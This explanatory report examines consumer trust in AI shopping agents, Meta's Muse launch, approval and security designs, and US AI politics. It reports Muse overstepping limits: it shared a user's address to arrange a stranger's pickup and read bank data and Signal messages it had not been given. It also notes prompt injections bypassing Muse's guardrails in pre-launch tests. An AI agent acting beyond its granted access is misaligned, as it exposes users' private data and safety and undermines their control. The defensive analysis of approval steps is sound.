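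Enjoyment of shopping is harder to assess as an obstacle. Landymore quotes Bryan MacDonald, a marketing director, who said that agents can solve shopping "but it's not really a problem to be solved". That may be true of clothes or gifts, but few people enjoy reordering printer ink. If enjoyment were the main obstacle, agents should make a much larger share of dull, repeated purchases than of other purchases. Forter publishes the average value of agents' orders by category, such as $509 for travel and $119 for food delivery, but not the number of orders, so there is no way to tell from its figures whether they do.

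Many people also don't use AI at any stage of shopping. Wahba cites an analysis by the consultancy Bain that found AI assistants bring in less than 1% of retailers' web traffic. Reluctance to let an agent pay can't explain this low share, because people who follow a link from an assistant can still pay however they like. The figure understates AI's influence on shopping, since some people get advice from AI and then go to the retailer's website themselves.

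Order sizes give mixed evidence about distrust among people who use agents. The average agent-placed order on Forter's network was worth $218 during the peak season, compared with $98 for purchases that people made directly. The higher average for agents would be surprising if cautious buyers were starting with cheap items, but a few expensive orders raise it. Over the three months from September, 72% of agents' orders were under $200, and 4% were over $1,000. Early users are also probably richer than other shoppers, and a larger share of what they delegate may be travel, which costs more.

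Distrust probably reduces purchases by agents, because most people tell pollsters they wouldn't let an agent pay on its own, and some of them surely mean it. But agents in 2026 often failed and had only just gained access to most shops, so they would have bought little even if the public had trusted them.

### Data that could separate the causes

AI companies could learn a lot from where agents' purchases fail. If an agent finds the right product at a good price and the buyer refuses to approve the purchase, distrust is a likely reason. If the agent can't find the product or complete the shop's payment form, the buyer never gets the chance to refuse.

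| Explanation | What it predicts | Records needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distrust | Buyers refuse at the approval step even when the agent has found what they asked for | Refusals, by product, price and refund terms |
| Poor performance | Agents fail before that step, or buyers return what they bought | Success and return rates for each agent |
| Lack of access to shops | Orders jump at a shop soon after agents can buy there | Weekly orders before and after the change |
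| Enjoyment of shopping | Agents place few orders for clothes and gifts but many for household supplies | Agents' share of orders in each category |
| Newness | People delegate more as they gain experience, even if the agent stays the same | Purchases by month since first use |

A buyer may refuse a purchase proposed by an agent because she sees the final price and decides she doesn't want the product, as people do on ordinary websites. To tell whether distrust of the agent plays a part, researchers would need to compare these refusals with abandoned carts for the same product at the same price.

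An experiment would be more convincing. A company could show randomly chosen users its agent's true success rate for the kind of product they want, and show other users nothing. The agent, the shops and the refund terms would be the same for both groups, so any difference in orders would come from what people believed about the agent. Offering a refund guarantee would test the effect of trust less well, because it changes the real risk as well as people's trust, so even someone with accurate beliefs would respond to it.

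Researchers could also ask people how much they trust an agent before giving them access to it, then track their purchases. That way, the trust people report would not be a result of having used the agent. For a fair comparison, everyone would need the same agent at the same price, and the researchers would have to account for how often each person shops online.

### What keeps people using AI

People may keep using AI they don't trust if it makes them feel more capable. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, by Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), is a study of 51 people in New York, Berlin and Singapore who used chatbots every day. "Agency" here means a person's ability to act and shape their own life, not AI agents. Between April and July 2025, the participants recorded videos of their AI use and gave interviews of about two hours, mostly at home or at work.

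Most participants said that chatbots had increased their agency in some way. Some finished tasks faster or thought more clearly. Others understood their own feelings better, got on better with colleagues or dealt more easily with complicated institutions such as health services. Participants rarely felt more able to influence society or the development of AI, and most were very sceptical about AI's effects on society.

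These people kept using chatbots after encountering errors. A business owner asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors and found ten hours before the meeting that it had produced nothing. She made the presentation herself but kept using the chatbot because she felt it had helped her so much in the rest of her life. A medical student who had received a false figure in investment advice said, "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place."

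This seems to contradict the experiments in which people abandoned a forecasting model after seeing its errors. The results may differ because Beacock and colleagues recruited only daily users, which excluded anyone who had given up after a bad error. Their participants had also benefited from chatbots in many ways before a given error, while people in the experiments knew the model only from its forecasts. The researchers work for Google or for a firm that collaborated on the study. Google also paid for the research and had an interest in finding that people value AI despite its faults.

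Pew's survey supports part of the finding with a much larger sample. Among all adults, 30% said chatbots helped their productivity and 5% said they hurt it. Since 49% used chatbots, about six in ten users reported a benefit. This makes continued use by worried people less surprising, though it doesn't show that the benefit caused them to continue.

This is compatible with Wheeler and colleagues' finding that trust best predicts how much of a task people want to delegate. Someone who uses a chatbot to think through a decision still makes the decision herself and can drop a bad suggestion, so she needs less trust than someone who hands over the whole task. One of Beacock and colleagues' participants, a salesman, said he would accept a small chance of error if being wrong would do him little harm. By that rule, he might use a chatbot for ideas but refuse to let an equally unreliable agent buy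 a laptop.

Agents may also give people less of the feeling of being capable that kept these participants using chatbots. Learning from a chatbot how to negotiate with a manager can make someone feel more capable, but having an agent reorder her shampoo probably just saves her a few minutes. But a person who struggles with online forms might feel much more capable with an agent. Beacock and colleagues collected their data before agents were widespread, so their study can't show whether agents have less of this effect.

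Stripe has published the closest thing to evidence on whether people return to shopping agents. Its chief economist, Ernie Tedeschi, said that consumers who use them "seem to be coming back". According to Faisal, one in three people who used an agent on Black Friday had never done so before. For every 100 people who shopped through agents the previous Friday, about 149 did so on Black Friday, of whom about 50 were new and 99 had used an agent before. Nearly all the growth could therefore have come from newcomers.

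Those figures don't measure what share of people who try an agent keep using it. In this example, 99 returning shoppers would be a poor result if 1,000 people had tried an agent by then and a very good one if only 150 had. Stripe could measure this share by reporting how many of the people who first bought through an agent in October, for example, bought through one again in each of the following months. The January and February figures would be especially useful because the holiday sales will no longer be drawing people in.

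## How agents have been released and designed

Meta's agent, Muse, placed more than half of the orders made by AI agents on Forter's network in late November, although Meta has a poor reputation on privacy. The company settled a privacy case with the US Federal Trade Commission in 2011 and paid a $5 billion penalty in 2019. Gear Live (2026) mentioned this history just after Muse launched, but called the agent's design careful. If distrust of a company can delay an agent's release or keep people from using it, there should be some sign of that in how Muse was released and used.

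### Muse's first ten weeks

Meta launched Muse on 8 September 2026, at first only for adults in the United States. According to ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026), the company stressed the agent's safety and privacy features. People could message Muse in its own app or in WhatsApp. Most of what it did was free, so price was a much smaller obstacle than for Google's agent.

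People downloaded Muse about 902,000 times in its first six days. By early October, more than 3 million people gave it at least one prompt a week and more than 4 million used it in some way, according to internal data in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*. Those who gave no prompts may have only read the suggestions Muse makes without waiting for one.

*Meta to launch Muse AI assistant in UK within weeks* (Ingham, 2026) reported that Muse had more than 11 million users in the United States and Canada by 9 November. Nine days later, a Reuters investigation, *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Paul, 2026), reported more than 10 million downloads. Muse can have more users than downloads because it also works in WhatsApp and on the web.

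These figures work out to about 150,000 downloads a day in the first six days and at least 140,000 a day over the following nine weeks. Early criticism of Muse evidently did not stop people from trying it. But Meta was promoting the app to its more than 3.6 billion users and had expanded it to Canada, so daily downloads might have risen if fewer people had distrusted the company.

Paul also reported that Meta disclosed that around a quarter of account holders used Muse each day. This is a strong result for a new app, but it doesn't show why the others didn't use it on a given day. Some may have lost trust in Muse, and others may have had nothing for it to do. 11 million users is less than 4% of adults in the United States and Canada, so Muse could have reached that number without winning over anyone who distrusts AI.

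Some Muse users came from an age group that had mostly avoided chatbots. Chow (2026) reported in *Meta's Muse AI Is Winning Over Older Adults. Privacy Experts Are Worried* that older Americans were using Muse for everyday tasks and companionship. They may have started because Muse was easy to use, rather than because they trusted AI more. Many people who avoid chatbots say they don't know how to use them, and messaging Muse in WhatsApp is much like messaging a relative. Meta would have to publish usage by age to show how common such use is among older people.

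Privacy experts objected to Muse for two reasons. In ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026), the cybersecurity consultant Tate Jarrow said he would not trust Meta with so much access to a person's information. Patrick Wardle, who co-founded a nonprofit focused on Apple device security, warned that malware could use Muse's access to hijack someone's "digital life", and advised people not to install it. Wardle's objection would apply to an equally powerful agent even if everyone trusted the company that made it.

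### How Muse carries out a task

Suppose a woman asks Muse to buy a birthday present and email her sister about it. Muse works on a *virtual machine*, a simulated computer on Meta's servers that holds her data and logins and that no other user's agent can reach. She chooses which accounts Muse can use. Meta (2026) explained that she can let Muse read her email without letting it send any.

Meta says that its agent Muse asks the user before taking sensitive actions, such as making purchases and sending emails. If the user has already given permission for a purchase, Meta's checking system, Sentinel, can let the order through without asking again. Requests for permission reach the user without passing through Muse's model, so an attacker who has taken control of the model through a web page can't change what the user sees.

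Once a user approves a purchase, Muse pays with a single-use card number, so it never gets their real card details, according to SiliconANGLE. It can't access their passwords either. Users can look up everything Muse has done or plans to do, tell it to forget something, or disconnect an account.

Meta keeps users' conversations with Muse away from its advertising systems, but Axios reported at launch that by default Meta can use what they ask Muse to improve its AI models. Users have to turn this setting off themselves. Meta also postponed its strongest privacy protection, the Muse Confidential VM, until later in 2026. That version would encrypt the whole virtual machine with a key that only the user holds. Without it, Meta's policy forbids the company from looking at users' data, but it technically could.

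| Feature | What it protects her from | Useful even if she fully trusts Meta? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate virtual machine | Other people's agents reaching her data | Yes |
| Sentinel | Mistakes by Muse and hidden instructions from attackers | Yes |
| Approval before emails and purchases | Messages and orders she doesn't want | Yes |
| Single-use card number | Theft of her card details | Yes |
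| Separation from advertising systems | Meta using her conversations to sell advertising | No |
| Training opt-out | Meta using her conversations to improve its models | No |
| Confidential VM (postponed) | Meta reading her data | Partly, since it would also stop someone who broke into Meta's systems |

Distrust of Meta best explains the features that protect users from Meta, though privacy law may also be a reason for them. Axios noted that Muse had more privacy options than Meta's earlier AI products. Distrust explains the approval step less well, because even a user who fully trusts Meta needs protection from an agent's mistakes.

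Distrust doesn't seem to have delayed the American launch. Meta launched without waiting a few months for the Confidential VM, the feature that would do most to reassure people like Jarrow. In a video, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described the Confidential VM as a higher standard "for those who want it", which suggests that he expected most people to use Muse without it.

### What went wrong, and what changed

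Less than three weeks after its launch, Meta's AI agent Muse arranged for a stranger to come to a user's home without the user realising it. *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) reports that Matt Robb had asked Muse to handle a Facebook Marketplace listing, and that Muse negotiated with a buyer, agreed a price, shared Robb's address and arranged the pickup. Meta investigated, and it was unclear at the time whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or Robb had already allowed it to take these steps.

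The second possibility is a problem with approval itself. A person who gives an agent standing permission to sell a bicycle may not realise that this includes permission to give out her address. Hutchinson (2026) argued in *Meta launches Muse in the EU* that controls are of little use to people who don't understand what they control.

On 18 November, Paul reported on more than two dozen internal posts in which Meta employees described unwanted behaviour by Muse. Some had received messages that seemed meant for other people, about childcare requests they had not made or orders they had not placed. One employee was discussing fishing weather with Muse when it told him the balances of two bank accounts, although he had never shared his bank account with it. Reuters could not establish whether Muse was leaking other people's data or making it up.

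Another employee received a reminder to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service that she had not connected to Muse. Reuters then worked with staff at Signal and the AI Now Institute, a research nonprofit, to reproduce this. On an Android phone, Muse read the messages through its permission to see notifications. On an Apple laptop, it used screenshots and tools meant for people with disabilities. Encryption protects a message in transit, but it doesn't stop software that can read the recipient's screen.

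A Meta spokesman called the examples "isolated incidents" and said that many of the apparent mix-ups between accounts were hallucinations, or information the model had made up, and that Meta had already dealt with them. *Meta Muse плутає розмови та може розголошувати особисті дані* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Meta later told TechCrunch that employees test different versions of Muse from the public's. That may explain some of the strange messages, but it does less to explain the Signal problem, because people outside Meta reproduced it.

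Muse asks for approval before it sends or buys something, which would have done little to prevent the incidents Reuters described, since those involved reading or inventing information. People had given their permission during setup, often without realising how far it went. Apple was the company that visibly tightened its controls. In the week of the Reuters report, it changed its operating system to give people more control over how agents use their data, after a magazine columnist accused Muse of reading private chats on his Mac.

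The report did not visibly slow Muse's expansion either. Meta launched it in Britain six days later, and Muse still placed most of the agent orders that Forter recorded over the Black Friday period. Weekly user numbers before and after 18 November would be a better test, because holiday shopping could have hidden a loss of users.

According to the law firm CMS, Meta withdrew another AI product, a feature that generated images using people's public posts, three days after launch. Users and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA had objected that Meta enabled it automatically, without asking the people whose posts it used. Distrust clearly changed a product in this case, but Meta probably had much less to lose by withdrawing one feature than by withdrawing Muse. The feature also affected many of the objectors even though they had not chosen to use it. People who distrust Muse can usually choose not to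 install it, so they have less reason to campaign against it.

### The later launches in Britain and the EU

Muse launched in Britain on 24 November, 11 weeks after its US launch, and in the European Union on 7 December, according to Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026). Four British regulators had already been preparing for personal agents: the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law; the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA); the data regulator (ICO); and the communications regulator, Ofcom. On 30 October they published *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a joint statement on how existing law applies to such agents, through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF).

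On 16 November, DRCF (2026) published the regulators' letter to ministers about the work and what they expected of companies. The regulators complained that companies had not been "consistently early or open" in approaching them, according to Loosemore (2026), in *Latest Agentic Score*. They seem to have worried that companies would launch before talking to them.

The CMA's talks with Meta changed the conditions of Muse's release. CMA (2026) said that after several weeks of talks, Meta had made its terms and conditions fairer to consumers, but it did not specify which terms had changed. The changes may cover responsibility for mistakes, since Reuters had found that Meta's terms held users responsible for the agent's actions, and the CMA said that terms should not contain surprises about responsibility.

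The ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026) said that Meta had agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme that would let the regulator examine the technology and users' experience of it. The FCA warned technology companies that an agent might be providing financial advice or payment services, and that financial rules would then apply whatever the company called itself (The News International's *Meta's Muse launch in Britain puts AI agents under UK regulatory spotlight* (2026)).

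Public distrust of AI is a poor explanation for the order of the launches. In Edelman's survey, Americans trusted AI slightly less than people in Britain and Germany, so Meta started with the least trusting of the three countries. Concern about AI is about as common in Canada as in the United States, and Canadians also received Muse before Europeans. Distrust of Meta itself could explain the delay only if it were much higher in Britain and the EU than in the United States and Canada.

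Existing law probably explains part of the British delay, but the CMA's talks with Meta can't account for all of it. The talks began only when Meta told the regulator about its plans, and they took up several of the 11 weeks. Meta may have spent some of the earlier weeks doing its own checks of British law. Unlike a robotaxi company in California, Meta did not need a permit to launch, so the regulators' influence came from the threat of enforcement afterwards.

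The rest looks like an ordinary staged release. A company that gives every user a virtual computer has a practical reason to add countries gradually. It also needs to work with local shops and payment services, and Ingham's report mentioned deals with retailers for the British launch. Companies often release software at home first and fix the worst faults before more people use it.

The release of Meta's earlier chatbot, Meta AI, supports the idea that law affects the timing of European launches more than public opinion does. The chatbot reached the EU about 18 months after its American launch in September 2023, and in the meantime Ireland's data regulator had asked the company to pause its plans to train AI on Europeans' posts. Muse reached the EU three months after its American launch. Public distrust could explain both delays only if it had fallen sharply between the two releases.

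GeekRadar's *Meta’s Muse arrives in the EU with separate controls for access* (2026) reported that users decide separately what Muse can read, whether Meta can train its models on conversations, and whether to approve a purchase or an email. American users had all of these choices in September. The clearest changes in Britain and the EU so far are therefore in the legal terms and oversight, with no obvious change in how much the agent can do by itself. Meta might have built a more cautious agent for Europeans if it had expected them to be more distrustful.

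### Approval steps in other agents

Most of the large AI companies put approval steps in similar places.

| Agent | When it asks | Other limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Muse (Meta) | Before purchases and emails | Single-use card number; users choose which accounts it can reach |
| ChatGPT agent (OpenAI) | Before purchases and other actions with real consequences | Users must watch some tasks, such as sending email; refuses bank transfers |
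| Gemini Agent (Google) | Before purchases and messages | Users can take over at any time |
| Comet (Perplexity), end of 2025 | Made purchases without asking once a user had told it to | – |
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | Before many commands and changes to files | Users can allow some actions in advance or turn on automatic checks |

Meta, OpenAI and Google all have their agents ask the user before spending money or writing to another person, the actions that are hardest to undo. This similarity suggests a shared cause, such as the same technical risks or distrust of AI in general. If each company were mainly responding to distrust of itself, Meta's confirmation steps should be stricter than those of companies with better reputations. Perplexity released Comet to the same American public without a confirmation step at checkout, so the step was avoidable.

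Fewer agents have spending limits that a user sets in advance, although many people say in surveys that they want such limits. In September 2025, Google proposed the Agent Payments Protocol, a technical standard for setting them. For example, a user who wants concert tickets can sign an instruction that states the maximum price, and the agent can then buy the tickets while she is asleep. The signature gives the shop and the bank evidence of what she authorised.

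Google presented the protocol as a way to prove that a user had authorised a purchase and to decide who is accountable if it goes wrong. These are mainly liability problems, and they would exist even if everyone trusted the agent. Solving them could still reduce distrust, since fewer than half of Blackbox's respondents expected the existing rules to protect them from an agent's mistakes.

### Conditions set by banks, card networks and retailers

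An agent can't act alone if businesses refuse to deal with it, however much autonomy its maker allows. JPMorgan Chase and other large American banks have blocked or restricted outside agents. Paul attributes such blocks by banks and retailers to the risks of agents that have deep access to people's devices and make mistakes.

Banks also have a financial reason to be careful about agents. American law generally requires a bank to refund electronic payments that its customer did not authorise. But a customer who gives an agent her login details may count as having authorised whatever it does with them. A bank that let agents use customers' accounts would have to argue with customers about which payments they had meant to make, and might have to refund some of them.

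Customers could be left without a refund from anyone when an agent makes a mistake. Meta's terms at launch made users responsible for Muse's actions. Stripe's Link covers lost or damaged items, price drops and returns of eligible purchases, which would help someone whose agent ordered the wrong television but probably not someone whose agent booked a non-refundable hotel for the wrong week. Given these refund rules, it is reasonable to refuse to let an agent book that hotel without approval, whatever one thinks of AI.

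Card networks have mostly chosen to allow agents to make payments, subject to conditions. Mastercard requires agents in its Agent Pay programme to register before they can make payments, and its November flight-booking trial tied each payment to the traveller's approval. These conditions reduce fraud and disputes, and the networks earn money when agents make more payments. The networks therefore have good reasons to impose such checks whether or not customers trust agents.

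Retailers have chosen very different rules. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026) compared four of them:

- QVC, the shopping channel, lets agents complete purchases.
- Tapestry, which owns the handbag brand Coach, sells through Google's AI tools but keeps agents away from its own checkout.
- Walmart lets shoppers choose a product in Google's Gemini, and then its own agent, Sparky, takes over the basket.
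- Amazon blocks outside agents while it builds its own.

The retailers' commercial interests explain these differences better than customers' distrust does, since many Americans shop at more than one of these companies. Walmart's arrangement keeps it in contact with its customers, while Amazon would lose some contact with its own if they bought its products through Meta's agent. ABC News reported that Muse users who tried to shop on Amazon saw a message that "unauthorized AI" broke the site's conditions of use.

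Amazon's refusal matters more than most because 59.7% of shoppers' most recent AI-assisted purchases ended on its own website, according to PYMNTS. Those shoppers had accepted advice from AI but could not have asked Muse to place the same orders. Amazon's block may therefore have greatly reduced agents' purchases even among people who trust agents, although some of these shoppers could have bought the same thing elsewhere.

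### Why companies ask for approval

Technical documents mostly present approval steps as a security measure. Anthropic tells developers that model errors or prompt injection can cause agents to take unintended actions. It lists Claude Code's permission rules among the security features that address these problems, which would need addressing just as much if every user trusted the company.

In tests before Meta launched Muse, prompt injections sometimes got past its guardrails, according to Mathrubhumi. Sentinel is meant to stop the agent from taking actions that nobody authorised. Sending approval requests straight to the user also makes sense mainly as a defence against attackers, since a company that only wanted to look careful would have had little reason to do it.

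These documents are biased, however, because a manual for programmers will naturally discuss attacks and errors, even if the company's managers also worry about customers' unease. When Zuckerberg spoke to the public, he gave a reason based on trust, saying Meta had built Muse for privacy "to make sure you can tell Muse what matters to you". He has also argued that companies don't need industry-wide safety standards because they already want to earn consumers' trust and avoid legal risks. Although he was arguing against regulation, both motives are plausible, and an approval step can serve both.

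When asking users for approval stops working, what companies do is better evidence than what they say about it. Anthropic found that Claude Code's users approved about 93% of its permission requests, and that they paid less attention to each request as they saw more of them. A user who approves almost everything without reading it may still feel in control but has little protection against an attack.

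Anthropic built an automatic mode that approves safer actions without asking the user. This fits a security motive for approval requests better than a wish to reassure people. A company that mainly wanted to reassure users would have a reason to keep the requests, since users could still feel in charge, whereas one that mainly wanted security would look for something that worked better. The change also made the product faster and more convenient, so Anthropic had a commercial reason for it too.

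The reason for Muse's approval steps can't be determined in the same way, because Meta has not removed them. If Muse became much more accurate and Meta still made people approve every purchase, distrust or liability would be the more likely reason. Security would be the more likely reason if Meta dropped the step as soon as errors became rare, while polls still showed as much distrust as before.

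### Whether users loosen approval with experience

Experienced users of Claude Code let it do more without asking for approval. In a 2026 study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, Anthropic found that new users let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people who had used it for around 750 sessions. The study observed behaviour on real work, so it avoids the main weakness of surveys about imaginary agents.

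The increase in automatic approval as users gain experience may overstate how much individuals change, because cautious people are probably more likely to quit. Suppose that 20 of 100 new users always let the agent approve its own actions and the other 80 never do. If only 50 of the cautious users quit, the share rises from 20% to 40% (20 of the remaining 50), although no one has changed their habits. To rule this out, Anthropic would have to follow the same users from their first session and track how their choices change.

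The same study found that experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Instead of approving actions in advance, they seem to let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong, which is different from simply trusting it more. Developers can work this way because they can usually see what the agent has changed and undo it.

Shoppers have fewer chances to intervene once an agent has placed an order or sent an email, so they may keep the approval step for longer. The CMA expected some loosening of these controls. It advised people to check their settings regularly and noted that some might start slowly and use an agent more as they became familiar with it.

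Meta could measure how far shoppers relax their control over Muse by tracking what share of users give it standing permission to buy things, how that share changes with each month of use, and whether users withdraw the permission after a mistake. Without these figures, the best evidence that people relax their control over agents comes from programmers, who differ from the public in their skills and in how easily they can undo an agent's work.

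## What legislation and regulators' decisions show

Meta did not need a government's permission to release Muse in the United States. Public distrust would restrict such agents through the law only if it led officials to write new rules or enforce existing ones more strictly. Political scientists have studied when public opinion has this effect, and their theories lead to different predictions about AI.

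### How opinion reaches law

Elections can bring the law closer to public opinion when voters replace officials who disagree with them, or when officials change their positions to keep their seats. Stimson, MacKuen and Erikson (1995), in *Dynamic Representation*, found both effects in American national politics. If elections work this way for AI, politicians who favour light regulation should lose, or should move towards stricter rules as an election approaches. Neither will happen if people vote mainly on other issues.

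Christopher Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, argued that people's demands depend on the policy they already have:

demand for more regulation = regulation people want − regulation they have

New rules should therefore reduce the demand for more, even if nobody has changed their mind about AI, and repealing rules should increase it. Both effects depend on people noticing the change. The model also makes a steady majority for stricter rules hard to interpret, because legislators may have ignored the public, or they may have added rules while AI became more capable and people came to want more regulation.

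In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2010), Pepper Culpepper used takeover rules in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands to explain why companies often get their way. Few voters followed the subject, and organised managers largely got the rules they wanted. He attributed this more to lobbying and legislators' deference to managers' expertise than to campaign donations. Politicians have more to gain by siding with voters when many of them are paying attention to an issue.

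If this account is right, AI companies should do well on technical questions, such as who pays when an agent books the wrong flight, and badly on subjects that make the news, such as chatbots that harm children.

### What Americans want from regulation

Most Americans want more regulation of AI, but the size of the majority depends on the question. When Rutgers researchers asked people to choose between strict regulation because of AI's potential risks and minimal regulation to promote innovation, 59% chose strict regulation and 25% chose minimal. In late September, Quinnipiac University found that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies after being told that standards might slow development, and 91% in the same poll considered AI guardrails important, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026).

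The Rutgers figure is probably the best guide to how people would split in a political debate, because the question included a reason for each side. Hardly anyone objects to "guardrails" when they haven't been told what the guardrails would forbid. However, the Rutgers sample came from an opt-in panel, so its exact percentages are less reliable than Quinnipiac's.

Majorities of both Democrats (62%) and Republicans (57%) supported strict AI regulation, although the parties had switched places after 2024 on which was more confident in AI. Most Republicans supported it even while a Republican president was trying to override state AI laws.

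Many of the same people doubt that regulation will work. Pew found that 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. If the two polls describe the same public, at least 26% of adults want strict regulation but don't expect the government to do it well (59% + 67% − 100%). Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that Americans also had little confidence in either party to manage AI. A politician therefore gains less support by promising rules, since voters may like the idea but doubt that her party can carry it out.

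The thermostatic model predicts that demand for rules would grow after the Trump administration reduced federal oversight in 2025. Doubts about the government's ability to regulate AI rose only among Democrats and fell among Republicans. Partisanship explains this split better than the thermostatic model does. A proper test would require asking people the same question about whether they want more or less regulation before and after the policy change.

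### How much voters care

Politicians can safely ignore a majority's view on an issue if that majority votes on other issues. Before the November 2026 midterm elections, 35% of adults told AP-NORC that AI was among the most important issues for their vote, compared with 85% for the economy, according to EconoTimes. In other polls, the share of people who called AI important ranged from 1% to 56%. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) compared several surveys of voters, and *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reported one by Cygnal, a Republican polling firm.

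| Poll | What it measured | Share (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NBC News exit poll | AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in the vote | 56 |
| AP-NORC, October | AI among the most important issues | 35 |
| Gallup, October | Data-centre construction extremely important to the vote | 30 |
| AP Voter Poll | AI data centres "crucial" | About 25 |
| TrueDot, October | Data centres the most important issue | 3 |
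| Cygnal, after the election | AI as what drove the vote | 1 |

Most of this range comes from differences in what the polls asked. A voter can name only one most important issue but can call many issues major factors. In NBC's exit poll, 89% said the cost of living was a crucial or major factor, and 56% said the same of AI and data centres, which put them well down the list.

An experiment by the polling firm TrueDot shows how much the form of a question matters. TrueDot randomly split 1,952 registered voters into two halves. It asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked only those who said yes how much. Of that whole half, 33% said data centres had influenced their vote. OpenAI paid for the survey and would benefit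 from a low number, but it paid for both halves, so its sponsorship can't easily explain the 24-point gap.

It seems that few people choose a candidate based on AI, but many would welcome action on it. When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on after winning, voters put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies.

### What the 2026 elections decided

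Voters had the most direct say over data centres. Lundry counted 47 local ballot measures on 3 November, and the side that wanted restrictions won 46 of them, with 73% of about 260,000 votes. Mills counted 40 wins for that side in 41 measures, and Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) gives 39 in 41.

Votes to restrict data centres are weak evidence of distrust of AI. In TrueDot's survey, the most common worry about data centres was higher electricity bills, at 23%, while 15% named harms from AI. The restrictive side averaged 79% of the vote on specific projects but only 51% on general rules about planning procedure, which suggests that people were mostly objecting to a building near their homes. The measures were also on the ballot in places where someone had already organised against data centres.

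These votes could still slow the deployment of agents. Agents run in data centres, so if companies can build fewer data centres, computing power will cost more and companies may limit what they offer for free. Public opposition would then affect all AI products, including ones that people trust.

The results for candidates are harder to interpret. Democrats who took hard lines on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). In Ohio's Senate race, Sherrod Brown ran advertisements calling his opponent "the face of data centers in Ohio" and won by about five points. But Reason, a libertarian magazine that favours data centres, noted that Democrats who featured data centres prominently in their advertisements tended to do worse than those who did not.

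Reason's explanation is that Democrats gained little by attacking data centres because Republicans had turned against them too. Another explanation is that candidates in difficult races were more willing to try the issue. Either way, Republicans were so unpopular in 2026 that Democrats might have won most of these races without mentioning data centres.

There is better evidence that politicians changed position before the election. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, told the event that Mills covered that governors Greg Abbott of Texas and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania had both become more sceptical of data centres as it approached. Abbott, a Republican, lost, and Shapiro, a Democrat, won. Mamo took their shifts as a sign of public resistance, though he had not seen either campaign's private polling.

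### What the industry's money bought

AI companies and their investors tried to influence the elections through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with a candidate. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, put their spending at $79 million across 68 seats in Congress. The Leading the Future network favors light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. A second network, Public First, has significant backing from Anthropic and supports stronger safeguards.

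Groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. This was their largest spending on a competitive race in November, and she lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". However, most Republicans that Public First supported in close races also lost, even though they favored regulation, so party probably mattered more than AI.

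A primary is a better test because all the candidates belong to the same party. In June, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's law on advanced AI and was running for Congress. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

Some accounts overstate the AI industry's defeat. White (2026) found in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* that super PACs funded by the two industries had lost nine of the 12 competitive races called by the morning after the election. But about two-thirds of the $250 million came from crypto companies. In a longer analysis, White explained that the most expensive loss was also theirs, because they had spent $64 million trying to keep Brown out of the Senate.

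Leading the Future seems to have noticed the public mood. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that AI super PACs changed tactics when they met opposition from both parties. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. If Culpepper is right, this matters less than it appears to, because companies can still lobby on technical rules that few voters follow.

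### When legislators sided with the public

The clearest victory for the public's stated view came in the Senate. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a large budget bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the clause.

The clause did best when few people had noticed it. It passed the House inside a bill of more than a thousand pages, and Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the bill, later said she had not known it was there. Opposition then grew to include 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors, and groups representing children and musicians. Culpepper's theory predicts this pattern when a little-noticed issue becomes prominent.

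But the margin exaggerates how much senators agreed. Ted Cruz, the clause's main supporter, had negotiated a weaker version with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. When she abandoned the deal, the clause had no chance, and even Cruz voted to remove it. Blackburn argued that it would let technology companies exploit children and artists. Governors and attorneys general also had a reason to object that was unrelated to AI, since the clause would have taken powers away from their states. Distrust of AI companies made their case easier, but the evidence suggests that concerns about specific harms and states' rights did more than polls to defeat the clause.

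In California, expert advice visibly influenced legislation. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most powerful models to test them for catastrophic risks and take precautions against those risks. He then asked a group of academics for recommendations. Their June 2025 report favoured public disclosure, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. The legislature wrote much of this into SB 53, which Newsom signed that September.

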